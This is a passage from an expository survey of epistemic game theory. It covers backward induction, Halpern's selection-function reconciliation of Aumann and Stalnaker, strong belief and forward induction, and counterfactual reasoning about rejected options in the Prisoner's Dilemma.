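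Other theorists thought that common knowledge of rationality was not even coherent in most games. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued this in the 1980s and 1990s. Their argument does not apply to Halpern's game, but it does apply to another three-move game in Pacuit and Roy's lectures:

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down at p1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob goes down at p2 | 1 | 6 |
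| Ann goes down at p3 | 7 | 5 |
| Nobody goes down | 6 | 6 |

In this game, the backward induction solution is for each player to go down at every position. Ann will go down at p1 if she and Bob are rational, he knows that she is, and she knows both that he is rational and that he knows she is. She can then work out that he would go down at p2 because he would expect her to go down at p3.

Suppose that Bob also knows everything just attributed to Ann. He can then work out that she will go down at p1. If she goes across instead, he cannot be at p2 and still know everything that was supposed to be common knowledge. She may have made a mistake, or she may not have expected him to reason this way. Reny concluded that rationality can be common knowledge only in games where backward induction leads play through every position.

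Aumann's theorem does not require Bob to know all this at p2. It is about what the players know of each other's strategies at a state where they know that play will not reach p2. Apt and Simon repeat Aumann's proof that his assumptions are consistent, which uses a model with a single state where everyone has the backward-induction strategy. In that state, each player knows all the strategies and is rational at every position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aumann called his claims about unreached positions "substantive conditionals" and said they were neither material nor counterfactual. Others read his model as a description of what players know before the game starts.

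In Halpern's game, backward induction does lead through all three positions, so Reny's objection does not arise. Aumann and Stalnaker still disagree about it.

### Halpern's reconciliation

Halpern adds a selection function f to Aumann's model. Given a state g and a position p, f returns the state used to judge what would happen if play reached p. The function must meet three conditions.

| Condition | Content |
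|---|---|
| F1 | Play reaches p at f(g, p). |
| F2 | If play reaches p at g, then f(g, p) = g. |
| F3 | The strategies at f(g, p) are the same as those at g for p and every position after it. |

F1 is Success and F2 is centering. F3 is specific to games. Under F3, supposing that play reached p means changing only what is needed to get there and keeping the players' plans for what comes next.

A player now counts as rational at p in state g if she is rational there in state f(g, p). As in Bozdag and Roy's rule, one first moves to the selected state and then uses the player's cell at that state. Halpern notes that this is a variant of the model Stalnaker published in 1996, designed to be as close as possible to Aumann's.

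The countermodel has five states. Ann always knows which state is actual. Bob knows it too, except that he cannot tell g2 from g3.

| State | Ann at p1 | Bob at p2 | Ann at p3 | Bob's cell | State selected for p2 | State selected for p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | down | down | across | {g1} | g2 | g4 |
| g2 | across | down | across | {g2, g3} | g2 | g4 |
| g3 | across | down | down | {g2, g3} | g3 | g5 |
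| g4 | across | across | across | {g4} | g4 | g4 |
| g5 | across | across | down | {g5} | g5 | g5 |

The three conditions determine every selection. For example, f(g1, p2) has to be a state where Ann goes across at p1, Bob goes down at p2 and Ann would go across at p3, and g2 is the only such state.

Both players are rational at every position in g1:

1. For p1, f selects g1 itself. Ann knows that Bob would go down at p2, which would give her 1. Going down at p1 gives her 2, so that is her best move.
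2. For p2, f selects g2, where Bob thinks that the actual state may be g3. If it is, Ann will go down at p3, and he would get 0 by going across. Since going down gives him 1, he does not know that going across is better, so his plan to go down is rational.
3. For p3, f selects g4. Ann gets 3 by going across, as she plans to do, and would get 0 by going down.

At g1, each player's cell contains only g1, so their rationality is common knowledge. Yet Ann goes down at once and each player gets 2, where backward induction would have given them 3 each.

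Under Aumann's definition, by contrast, Bob is not rational at p2, because the definition uses his cell at g1. At g1 he knows that Ann would go across at p3, so he knows that going across at p2 would give him 3 instead of 1. The model is therefore not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem. Aumann judges a player's choices at all positions by a single state of knowledge, whereas Stalnaker allows a different one for each position.

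The countermodel is consistent, even though at g1 it is common knowledge that Ann would go across if play reached p3, and Bob would think she might go down at p3 if play reached p2. Both claims can hold because f selects g4 for p3 and g2 for p2. At g4, Bob trusts Ann, which fits with his having gone across himself, as he must have for play to reach p3. Similarly, it can be true that a match would light if struck but not if soaked and struck.

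### The condition that restores Aumann's theorem

Halpern then adds a fourth condition, F4, which requires that supposing play has reached p opens no new possibilities about play from p on. More exactly, if x is any state in a player's cell at f(g, p), her cell at g must contain a state y with the same strategies as x for p and every position after it.

The countermodel violates F4. At g2, Bob's cell contains g3, where Ann would go down at p3, but his cell at g1 contains only g1, where she would go across.

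Halpern proves that under F1 to F4, common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction even in Stalnaker's sense of "rational". Suppose that rationality is common knowledge at a state. It is then also common knowledge at every state that one can reach from there by moving from one state to another within some player's cell, any number of times. Call these the linked states. The proof shows that strategies at all linked states follow backward induction, starting with the last positions of the game:

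1. Let p be a position where every move ends the game, and let h be a linked state. The player who moves at p is rational at f(h, p), so she chooses her best ending there. By F3, her strategy at h makes the same choice.
2. Let p be an earlier position, and suppose that at all linked states the strategies follow backward induction at every position after p. Suppose also that at some linked state h, the strategy of the player who moves at p makes some other move there.
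3. By F3, she makes that other move at f(h, p) too. She is rational there, so she does not know that the backward-induction strategy would be better. Her cell at f(h, p) must therefore contain a state x where her own strategy does at least as well from p on.
4. By F4, her cell at h contains a state y with the same strategies as x from p on. Since y is a linked state, everyone follows backward induction after p at y, and so also at x.
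5. If everyone follows backward induction after p, any other move at p gives her strictly less, because there are no ties. This contradicts step 3.

The proof uses F4 only at step 4. Without it, x could contain any strategies after p. In the countermodel, h is g1, p is p2 and x is g3, and in g3 Bob's better move at p2 is to go down. Aumann's own proof doesn't need a counterpart to F4, because he judges the choice at p by what the player knows at h.

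Under F4, a player who supposes that play reached p may rule out possibilities about later play that she had left open, but may not add any. Halpern points out that keeping her beliefs about later play exactly the same would also require the converse condition, and that Aumann's theorem does not need it.

### Whether a surprise is evidence about later moves

F4 is reasonable if whatever caused the surprising move does not affect later moves. Ann's hand may have slipped at p1, or she may have misread the payoffs and since noticed the mistake. Her decision at p3 is also very easy, because she gets 3 by going across and nothing by going down, whatever she thinks of Bob. If he was sure before the game that she would go across there, one odd move at p1 may not make him doubt it.

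In the countermodel, however, Bob has a reason for doubt. Ann always knows his strategy, so at both g2 and g3 she went across at p1 knowing that he would go down at p2, which gave her a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Having just made that mistake, she could make another.

In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Wlodek Rabinowicz describes part of the standard objection to backward induction. A long stretch of irrational play may weaken a player's disposition to act rationally, and it seems unreasonable to expect everyone to stay confident in future rationality whatever happens. Rabinowicz still defends backward induction for games in which it tells players to end the game at every position. Ken Binmore began pressing the objection in 1987. His main claim is that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after a deviation from it, and in *Rationality and Backward Induction* he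 says he believes this is now generally accepted.

The objection becomes stronger with each deviation, and several are possible in the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Apt and Simon describe a six-move version in which two players take turns.

| Who stops, and when | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| first player, move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second player, move 2 | 0 | 2 |
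| first player, move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| second player, move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| first player, move 5 | 5 | 3 |
| second player, move 6 | 4 | 6 |
| nobody | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction tells everyone to stop at every move, so the first player stops immediately and the players get 1 and 0. Suppose play reaches move 4. The second player gets 4 by stopping. If he continues, he gets 3 if the first player stops at move 5, and 6 if she continues and he then stops at move 6. He therefore does better on average by continuing if the chance that she will continue at move 5 is, in his view, more than one in three. She has already continued at moves 1 and 3, but if he was certain before the game that she would stop at move 5, F4 requires him to still be certain of it.

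F4 is therefore best understood as an assumption about particular players, not a requirement of rationality. F1 to F3 leave open how much Bob should learn from a surprise, but under F4 a surprise should never make him consider a later move that he had ruled out. Whether that is right depends on why Ann went across, and Bob cannot learn this from the payoffs or from common knowledge of rationality.

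### Samet's functions as selection functions

Samet's functions, which he calls hypothesis transformations, can represent the same dispute. Given his cell {g1} and the hypothesis that play reaches p2, Bob's function returns {g2, g3}. F4 would require it to return a cell where Ann is certain to go across at p3.

Halpern showed in 1999 that selection functions can be used in place of Samet's transformations. Bob's hypothetical knowledge at g1 is what he knows at the state the selection function returns. It does not matter whether that state is g2 or g3, because they are in the same cell and he knows the same things at both. For this to work in general, the selection function must meet two conditions that Samet's transformations meet but F1 to F3 do not guarantee. It must lead to the same new cell from every state in a player's cell, and it must stay in the present cell if the hypothesis is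 true somewhere there. Halpern mentions the second condition as a reasonable one to impose in games, but does not impose it. The countermodel satisfies that condition, so imposing it would not have excluded the countermodel.

In the 1999 paper, each player has their own selection function. The 2000 paper uses one function for all players because Halpern didn't need anything more general to explain the dispute.

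### Beliefs at unexpected positions

Bob would form his beliefs at p2 by learning that Ann had gone across. A plausibility order or a system of conditional probabilities already represents such beliefs, provided that Bob has not ruled out Ann's move irrevocably. Several theories of games therefore use no selection function to describe what players believe at unexpected positions. These theories differ in which beliefs the players keep.

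Stalnaker took this approach in 1998, using a plausibility order of the kind he had introduced in 1996. He considered players who treat what they learn about one player as no evidence about any other, an assumption he called epistemic independence. Suppose that a third player, Carol, moves at p3 in Halpern's game instead of Ann. If Bob believes that Carol is rational, he expects her to go across at p3. Ann's surprising move does not change his belief about Carol, so he goes across. If Ann believes all this, she goes across too. Under epistemic independence, common belief in rationality leads to backward induction in games where nobody moves twice. The assumption does not help in the original game, because Bob's doubts are about the same player who surprised him.

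Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi (2002) instead start from strong belief. A player strongly believes a proposition if she believes it at the start and continues to believe it at every position that is compatible with it. Suppose that both players are rational and strongly believe that the other is, strongly believe that this is so, and so on. In Halpern's game, they reason as follows:

1. A rational Ann would not go down at p3. She would therefore either go down at p1 or go across at both her positions.
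2. If Bob sees Ann go across at p1, he can explain it as a rational move, since she may have expected him to go across. He therefore has to keep believing that she is rational. He concludes that she will go across at p3, and goes across himself.
3. Ann foresees this and goes across at p1.

The result is the backward induction outcome, in which each player gets 3. Strong belief rules out the Bob in the countermodel because he treats Ann's move as a mistake when he could have found a good reason for it.

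In 2012, Pacuit and Roy described common strong belief in rationality as the dominant account of backward induction. In games without ties, it leads to the same play as backward induction but can lead to different strategies. In the following four-move game, Ann moves at p1 and p3, and Bob moves at p2 and p4.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down at p1 | 3 | 0 |
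| Bob goes down at p2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann goes down at p3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob goes down at p4 | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody goes down | 5 | 3 |

In the backward induction solution, both players again go down everywhere. Suppose that Ann goes across at p1 and that Bob strongly believes she is rational. She gave up 3, and the only ending that gives her more is the last one, with 5. Bob therefore concludes that she plans to go across at p3, hoping that he will go across at p4. He has to give up the belief that she expected him to be rational, since a rational Bob would go down at p4, but he can still believe that she is rational. So he goes across at p2, intending to go down at p4 and get 4. Game theorists call this forward induction, because Bob uses Ann's earlier move to predict her later one. If Ann is rational and foresees Bob's plan, she expects at most 2 from going across at p1, so she goes down and gets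 3, as in the backward induction solution.

The result for strong belief depends on which beliefs the model allows. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Context-Dependent Forward Induction Reasoning*, study games whose context leads players to rule out certain beliefs. The players may then be unable to explain each other's moves as rational, and outcomes that strong belief would otherwise exclude may become possible. In Halpern's game, suppose everyone takes it for granted that Ann expects Bob to go down at p2. Going across at p1 is then irrational on any belief Ann could have. If she does it, Bob can no longer believe that she is rational, and strong belief puts no further limit on what he expects at p3. He may expect her to go down there, and so go down himself at p2. Ann was then right to expect this and to go down at p1, so each gets 2, as at g1.

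Baltag, Smets and Jonathan Zvesper (2009) keep the standard rule for conditional belief but enlarge the information cells. At the start of a game, a player's information excludes none of the ways play could go. Bob may believe that Ann will go down at p1, but he does not know it irrevocably, so his beliefs conditional on her going across are not vacuous. The drawback is that Ann does not irrevocably know her own future moves either, whereas in Aumann's model she knows her whole strategy.

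They also define rationality in terms of present and future moves only, since nobody can change a past move. Bob can therefore learn that Ann has just moved irrationally and still believe, without contradiction, that she is rational from now on. Belief in rationality is stable if no sequence of moves would make a player give it up. If the players are rational and it is common knowledge that they stably believe in each other's rationality, the game reaches the backward induction outcome.

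Andrés Perea assumes that players believe in their opponents' future rationality. At every position, a player believes that the others will choose rationally from then on, whatever they have done so far, that the others believe this too, and so on. In games without ties where players see all earlier moves, this gives the full backward-induction strategies as well as the backward-induction play. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such players as treating every position as the start of a new game. The assumption fails in Halpern's countermodel, because Bob at g2 thinks that Ann may go down at p3.

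Bonanno reaches a conceptually similar result in *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction* (2013), using models without strategies. These models contain only the beliefs that players actually have when it is their turn to move, so they do not need to specify what a player would believe at a position that play does not reach.

| What Bob believes at p2 | His move in Halpern's game | His move in the four-move game |
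|---|---|---|
| Ann went across for a good reason, if there is one (strong belief) | across | across |
| Ann will be rational from now on, whatever her reason was (stable belief, future rationality) | across | down |

In the four-move game, Bob gets 2 by going down at p2. If he goes across, he gets 4 if Ann goes across at p3 and 1 if she goes down, so going across is better if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that she will go across. Under strong belief, he is certain that she will, because she must have had a reason for passing up a payoff of 3. Under belief in future rationality, he is certain that she won't, because she should expect him to go down at p4. Neither theory allows him a probability in between, though he has grounds for one if he thinks that Ann may have planned her move or may simply have slipped.

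## The options a player has rejected

When players move at the same time, nobody has to react to a surprising move. But in most models each player knows her own choice, so when she asks what a rejected option would have given her, she still supposes something that is false at every state she considers possible.

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

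| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann gets 1 more by defecting, whatever Bob does, and the same goes for Bob. But both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Theorists disagree about whether cooperating can ever be rational, and much of the dispute is about what Ann may believe would have happened if she had defected.

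### Why Ann's beliefs about Bob are not enough

Bonanno counts a choice as rational if it is the best one given the chooser's preferences and beliefs, however strange those beliefs are. In 2011 a radio preacher predicted that the Rapture would come on May 21, and some of his followers gave up their jobs and sold their homes to spread the news. By this definition they acted rationally, because they believed him.

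Suppose that Ann has made up her mind to cooperate and believes that Bob will cooperate too, so she expects 2. Whether cooperating is her best choice depends on what she thinks defecting would have given her:

- If she thinks Bob would still have cooperated, she believes that she would have got 3, and cooperating is a mistake.
- If she thinks Bob would have defected as well, she believes that she would have got 1, and cooperating is her best choice.

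A model that contains only states and beliefs is the same in both cases. Ann cooperates at every state in B(s), the set of states compatible with her beliefs. Under the standard rule, she therefore believes, conditional on defecting, both that Bob cooperates and that he defects.

Ann might think that if she had defected, Bob would have defected too, because he is in exactly her position and probably reasons as she does. Bonanno represents this belief with two states and a selection function for Ann. Both players cooperate at cc and defect at dd, and at each state Ann is certain that she is in that state. Given the condition that she defects, her function selects dd at cc. At cc she therefore believes that defecting would have given her 1, so she is content with the 2 she gets by cooperating.

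### What Aumann holds fixed

In 1987 Aumann defined rational choice without mentioning counterfactuals. In Bonanno's simplified version, Ann's choice a at state s is irrational if she has another option x such that

π(x, b(t)) > π(a, b(t)) for every t in B(s),

where b(t) is Bob's move at t and π is Ann's payoff. If there is no such x, her choice is rational. Aumann's own version gives Ann probabilities and compares average payoffs.

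By this definition, cooperating is irrational in every model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including the model with cc and dd, because defecting gives Ann a higher payoff whichever move Bob makes. At cc, Ann believes that Bob cooperates, and defecting would give her 3 instead of 2.

The left side of the inequality pairs x with Bob's move at t, but Ann chooses a at t, not x. The comparison is fair only if she believes that Bob would have made the same move had she chosen x. Shin observed in 1992 that when game theorists do not invoke counterfactuals, the assumptions are "buried implicitly in the discussion".

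Bonanno points out that keeping Ann's beliefs about Bob fixed, which may look like the smallest possible change, requires something else to change. Suppose that Ann and Bob want to go to the same event. Ann gets 2 and Bob 3 if both go to the concert, Ann gets 3 and Bob 2 if both go to the match, and both get nothing if they end up apart. Ann goes to the concert because she believes that Bob will. In the closest state where she goes to the match, she is no longer rational if she still believes that Bob is at the concert. To be rational there, she must think that Bob may be at the match.

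### Independence of beliefs and independence of causes

Bonanno states Aumann's hidden assumption in two forms, one for each way of representing what Ann believes about the options she rejected.

| | Selection function | Requirement, for every option x |
|---|---|---|
| Belief independence | Ann's own, which returns the states she would consider possible under a supposition | Supposing that she chooses x, she considers exactly the same moves by Bob possible as she does now. |
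| Causal independence, as Ann believes it | an objective one, which returns what would in fact be so | At every state t in B(s), Bob's move at the states selected for "Ann chooses x" is the same as at t. |

Ann has to believe that her choice has no effect on Bob's, but this belief may be false. In one of Bonanno's examples, a player thinks she is in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but her opponent is a computer that receives her choice and copies it, so she would do best to cooperate. It is still rational for her to defect if she believes that her opponent will defect whatever she does.

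Bonanno argues that in simultaneous games it makes no relevant difference whether a modeller uses the objective selection function or Ann's own. We can construct Ann's function by applying the objective one to each state in B(s) and pooling the results. Causal independence then implies belief independence, and a slightly weaker version of causal independence is equivalent to belief independence. Bonanno thinks, however, that the objective function may be too restrictive for games with several moves.

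The small difference between the two forms can matter when Ann has probabilities. Suppose she cooperates and thinks Bob cooperates with probability 0.8, but also has the odd belief that he would have done the opposite of whatever he is doing if she had defected. She considers both of his moves possible under either supposition, so belief independence holds, but causal independence fails. She expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from cooperating and thinks defecting would have given her an expected 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so she considers cooperating better. To exclude such cases, belief independence has to fix the probability Ann gives to each of Bob's moves, not only which moves she thinks possible.

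### Shin, Zambrano and Board

Three authors built explicit theories of the rejected options.

| | What the function selects for "Ann chooses x" | Which beliefs about Bob count | When the verdict is the same as Aumann's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin (1992) | the nearest point in a space of Ann's possible beliefs | her present ones, which the selected point shares | always |
| Zambrano (2004) | one state, the closest according to Ann | those she would have at the selected state, for both options | if those beliefs about Bob's choice are the same as her present ones |
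| Board (2006) | one state from each state she considers possible | her present ones, but for x she takes Bob's moves from the selected states | if she believes in causal independence |

Shin makes independence an axiom. In his theory, the closest point at which Ann chooses differently is the one where she gives the other players' moves the same probabilities as she actually does. A player is rational in his sense exactly when she is rational in Aumann's.

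Board applies belief first and then the selection function. He calls Ann causally rational if she does not believe that another option would have given her more. Because he does not build in independence, cooperating can be causally rational, as it is at k1 in this model of Bonanno's:

| State | Ann | Bob | Ann's B | State selected for "Ann defects" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (actual) | cooperates | cooperates | {k2} | k4 |
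| k2 | cooperates | cooperates | {k2} | k3 |
| k3 | defects | defects | {k3} | k3 |
| k4 | defects | cooperates | {k4} | k4 |

1. At k1, Ann believes that the actual state is k2, where both cooperate, so she expects 2.
2. From k2, the function selects k3 on the condition that she defects. Bob defects there, so she believes that she would have got 1.
3. She therefore does not believe that defecting would have been better, and cooperating is causally rational.

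Ann is wrong about what Bob would do if she defected. At k1, the function selects k4, where Bob still cooperates, so defecting would really have given her 3. The players make the same moves at k1 and k2, and the two states differ only in what would have happened if Ann had defected, so that is her only mistake.

Zambrano applies the selection function first. He moves to the closest state where Ann chooses x, takes the beliefs she has there, and uses them to evaluate both x and her actual choice. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma can never pass this test, because defecting pays more than cooperating on any one set of beliefs about Bob. To separate Zambrano's verdict from Aumann's, Bonanno uses another game:

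| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes up | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes down | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The model has two states. At m1 Ann goes down and Bob goes right, so both get 0. At m2 Ann goes up and Bob goes left. At each state Ann knows which state is actual. At m1, her selection function returns m2 for the condition that she goes up.

| Definition | What it compares at m1 | Is going down rational? |
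|---|---|---|
| Aumann | Bob goes right in both cases: up gives 1, down gives 0 | no |
| Zambrano | Bob goes left in both cases: up gives 2, down gives 4 | yes |
| Board | up with Bob going left gives 2, down with Bob going right gives 0 | no |

Zambrano also requires Bob to make the same move at the selected state as at the original one, and the example violates this requirement. Adding a third state, m3, fixes this. At m3, Ann goes up, Bob goes right, and Ann wrongly believes that she is at m2. If the function selects m3 instead of m2, Zambrano's verdict is the same, because it depends on what Ann believes at the selected state, not on what Bob does there.

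It is strange to call Ann rational at m1, where she expects to get nothing and believes that going up would have given her more. Zambrano's test is easier to understand as a test of whether a switch would last. If Ann had gone up, she would have believed that Bob was going left and wished she had gone down.

### Players who can see through each other

Independence fails most plainly when a player's choice may leak. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass 2018) describes two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain and being sued costs a lot, so the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Say the gain is 1, the cost is 100, and a firm thinks a decision to sue has a 2% chance of leaking and leading the other firm to sue too. If it expects the other firm to cooperate unless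 there is a leak, it gets 0 by cooperating and expects 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1 from suing, so it does better to cooperate.

Halpern and Pass keep the original game and add a function that takes a state, a player and an option, and returns the state that would result once everyone had finished reacting to that player's switch to the option. If she already chooses the option at the original state, the function returns that state. They could instead have written the leaks into the game as extra moves, but a firm might react to a leak, its reaction might leak as well, and so on without limit.

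Ann's beliefs about an option x come from her present probabilities by imaging, which moves the probability of each state to the state selected from it for "Ann chooses x". She is rational if her expected payoff from her actual choice is at least as high as her expected payoff from every other option, under the probabilities moved for that option. She might judge an option she is now rejecting differently if she were about to take it, perhaps because only a reckless mood would lead her to. Halpern and Pass allow for this, and their main results hold whether or not her judgment would change.

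They also define an operator for counterfactual belief. Ann counterfactually believes F if F has probability one under the moved probabilities for every option she has, including the one she chose. No probability moves for the option she chose, so counterfactual belief implies ordinary belief.

Common counterfactual belief of rationality holds when everyone is rational, everyone counterfactually believes that everyone else is rational, everyone counterfactually believes that everyone else has this same counterfactual belief, and so on. The definition requires these beliefs only about other players. If Ann supposes that she makes a foolish choice, she can expect Bob to remain rational, but she has no reason to think that her own choice would be rational.

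The choices compatible with this depend on the selection function. If a player's switch never changes the others' choices or beliefs, they are the rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is best given some belief about the others' strategies, where those strategies are also best given some belief, and so on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defecting is rationalizable.

If the selection function is unrestricted, the compatible strategies are those that survive repeated deletion of minimax dominated ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other strategy. No belief can justify such a strategy, because switching would give a higher payoff whatever the others are doing now and whatever they would do after the switch. Any other strategy can be justified, because Ann can believe that the others are now making the moves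 that suit her best and would make the moves that suit her least if she switched. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore survives, since its best payoff is 2 and the worst payoff from defecting is 1.

Repeated deletion can still rule out many options. In a game from Halpern and Pass, two players each announce a number from 1 to k, where k is 4 in this example. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the player who announced the larger one receives an extra 0.5.

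| Round | Numbers left | Most that the lowest number can give | Least that any higher number can give | Number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

Only 4 survives, so both players announce 4, however strongly each believes that the other would react to a switch.

The game also shows why the belief in rationality has to be counterfactual. Suppose that both players announce 2 and know it, and each thinks that if she switched to 3 or 4, the other would drop to 1. Switching would then give her 1.5 instead of 2, so both are rational, and it can be common belief that they are. But announcing 1 is never rational, so if Ann must believe that Bob would still be rational after her switch, she cannot believe that he would drop to 1.

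In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, defecting is a rational way to punish, so mutual cooperation survives even if the players know each other's choices. Halpern and Pass prove that when players have this knowledge, each must also get at least as much as she could guarantee herself against the surviving strategies. In this game that is 1, which she can guarantee by defecting. Ann therefore cannot cooperate while knowing that Bob defects, since she would get 0.

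### Whether rationality requires independence

The case for independence starts from the fact that, in a simultaneous-move game, Ann and Bob each choose without knowing the other's choice, so she cannot change his choice by changing her own. Stalnaker takes this to be part of what defines such a game, and William Harper calls causal independence part of the idealization built into it. Both would say that Ann's choice would be rational if her beliefs were true, but that she has misunderstood the game.

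The argument is meant to work even if Ann is sure that she and Bob will choose alike. If they are certain to match, the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects will not happen, but they are still causally possible. Causal decision theorists hold that a rational chooser has to consider what each act would cause, including acts she is sure she will not perform.

The example of the leaking firms does not refute this argument. A defender of independence can say that the firms are not playing a simultaneous game, since one may learn the other's decision before acting. But the defender then has to describe the game they are playing, with its unlimited series of leaks and reactions. Halpern and Pass avoid this by dropping independence.

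A deeper objection is that logic does not require independence. The principles of belief revision make Ann's beliefs under different suppositions cohere with each other, but they do not determine what she believes about Bob. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green suggested in 1999 that the laws of nature could bind two identical players to choose alike even though neither choice caused the other. They drew an analogy with quantum mechanics, where measurements on two distant particles can be correlated without either influencing the other. They represented causal possibility separately from belief, counting one state as causally possible relative to another if everything that happens in it is consistent with the laws of nature in the other. They granted that this reading of the players' identity may be controversial.

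Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2003) proposes an equilibrium concept in which a player may have different expectations about the others for each of her own actions. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is one such equilibrium. This seems to require each player's action to influence the other's, which would be an unintelligible causal loop. Spohn replies that the players need only believe that their actions may have a common cause.

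Game theorists already accept that a player may believe a common cause links the choices of two other players. Aumann gives the example of three players, two of whom went to the same business school. The third does not know what the school teaches, but thinks it likely that its graduates will act alike, even though they choose separately. Bonanno concludes that Ann's belief that Bob would match her choice may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

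The business school example supports a weaker conclusion. If the third player learned what one graduate did, she should revise her opinion of the other, because the choice would be evidence about what the school teaches. But Ann is asking what Bob would have done if she had chosen otherwise. On Rott's account of subjunctive supposing, we keep the past fixed up to about the time of the supposed event. The school's teaching, the common cause of both choices, lies in that past, so supposing that Ann had defected changes neither the teaching nor Bob's move. The argument for cooperating therefore also needs the premise that a player should treat each of her options as evidence about its causes when she chooses.

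Keith DeRose supplied part of that premise in 2010, when he argued that people deciding what to do reason with indicative conditionals. Someone who is still deciding can think "If I set off at four, I will avoid the traffic", but "If I had set off at four, I would have avoided the traffic" makes sense only afterwards. Indicatives and counterfactuals often lead to different answers, so on DeRose's view the dispute over independence is partly about which kind of supposition to use in making a decision.

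### Beliefs before the choice

While Ann is deciding, she does not yet know that she will not defect, and several philosophers hold that she cannot know it. Spohn wrote in 1977 that a model of a decision must not contain the agent's probabilities for her own acts, and Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, the trouble with rejected options comes from representing Ann's beliefs too late, after she has chosen.

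Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, represents a player's beliefs before she has decided what to do. A state specifies only how the game is played, not what players would do at positions that play does not reach. Whenever a player has to move, she must consider possible, for each of her options, at least one state where she takes it. Taking an option is therefore never a condition she knows to be false, so the model needs no selection function. Because the state also specifies which option she takes, she can have the same beliefs at two states and be rational at only one of them.

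By Bonanno's definition, a player believes that one option is better than another if the least she thinks it might give her is more than the most she thinks the other might. Her choice is rational if she does not believe that any other option is better. Applied unchanged to Ann in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the definition gives these results:

| What Ann considers possible before she chooses | Cooperating gives her | Defecting gives her | Rational choices |
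|---|---|---|---|
| Bob will do whatever she does | 2 | 1 | cooperating |
| Bob will cooperate whatever she does | 2 | 3 | defecting |
| any combination of moves | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | both |

The vacuity is gone, but the dispute over independence remains, and is now about whether Ann may consider only the matching outcomes possible. The last row raises a separate problem, because cooperating counts as rational there even though Ann thinks that Bob's move has nothing to do with hers, and even though defecting gives her a higher payoff against each of his moves. The definition compares the best result of one option with the worst of another, as minimax domination does, without holding Bob's move fixed.

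That causes no problem in the games Bonanno had in mind, where each player sees all earlier moves and can react to them. Bonanno's *Rational play in games* extends the approach to games with imperfect information, in which a player may have to move without knowing what others have done. These include simultaneous games, where a good definition of rationality has to compare Ann's options while holding Bob's move fixed.

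James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Martin Peterson have argued against the principle that deliberation excludes prediction, and R. Duncan Luce held as early as 1959 that it sometimes makes sense to assign probabilities to one's own choices. Most people are sure that they will not jump out of the window today, yet they still seem free to decide. Itzhak Gilboa answers that such confidence concerns later choices, which we should treat as the decisions of a different agent. He wants to exclude beliefs about a choice only at the moment of choosing. By the same reasoning, a player who moves twice may have firm expectations about her second move while she makes her first, but not about the first move itself.

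Bonanno accepts that a player who cannot predict her choice also cannot know that it will be rational. The player can still believe that everyone who moves later will be rational, which is enough for his characterization of the backward-induction outcome, though it does not give the full backward-induction strategies. A referee objected that, without hypothetical beliefs, it may be impossible to model how players reason in games with several moves. Bonanno replied that his models include each player's beliefs about the consequences of every option she has at her turn, and that these beliefs explain the moves she actually makes.

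The models cannot settle whether a player was right about the options she rejected. If Ann defects, they can show that she believed Bob would defect if she cooperated, but not whether he would have. Bonanno notes that settling this would require adding a selection function. He sees little value in adding one, since the rationality of a choice depends only on the player's beliefs. It would still be needed to determine whether Ann missed a chance to get 2.
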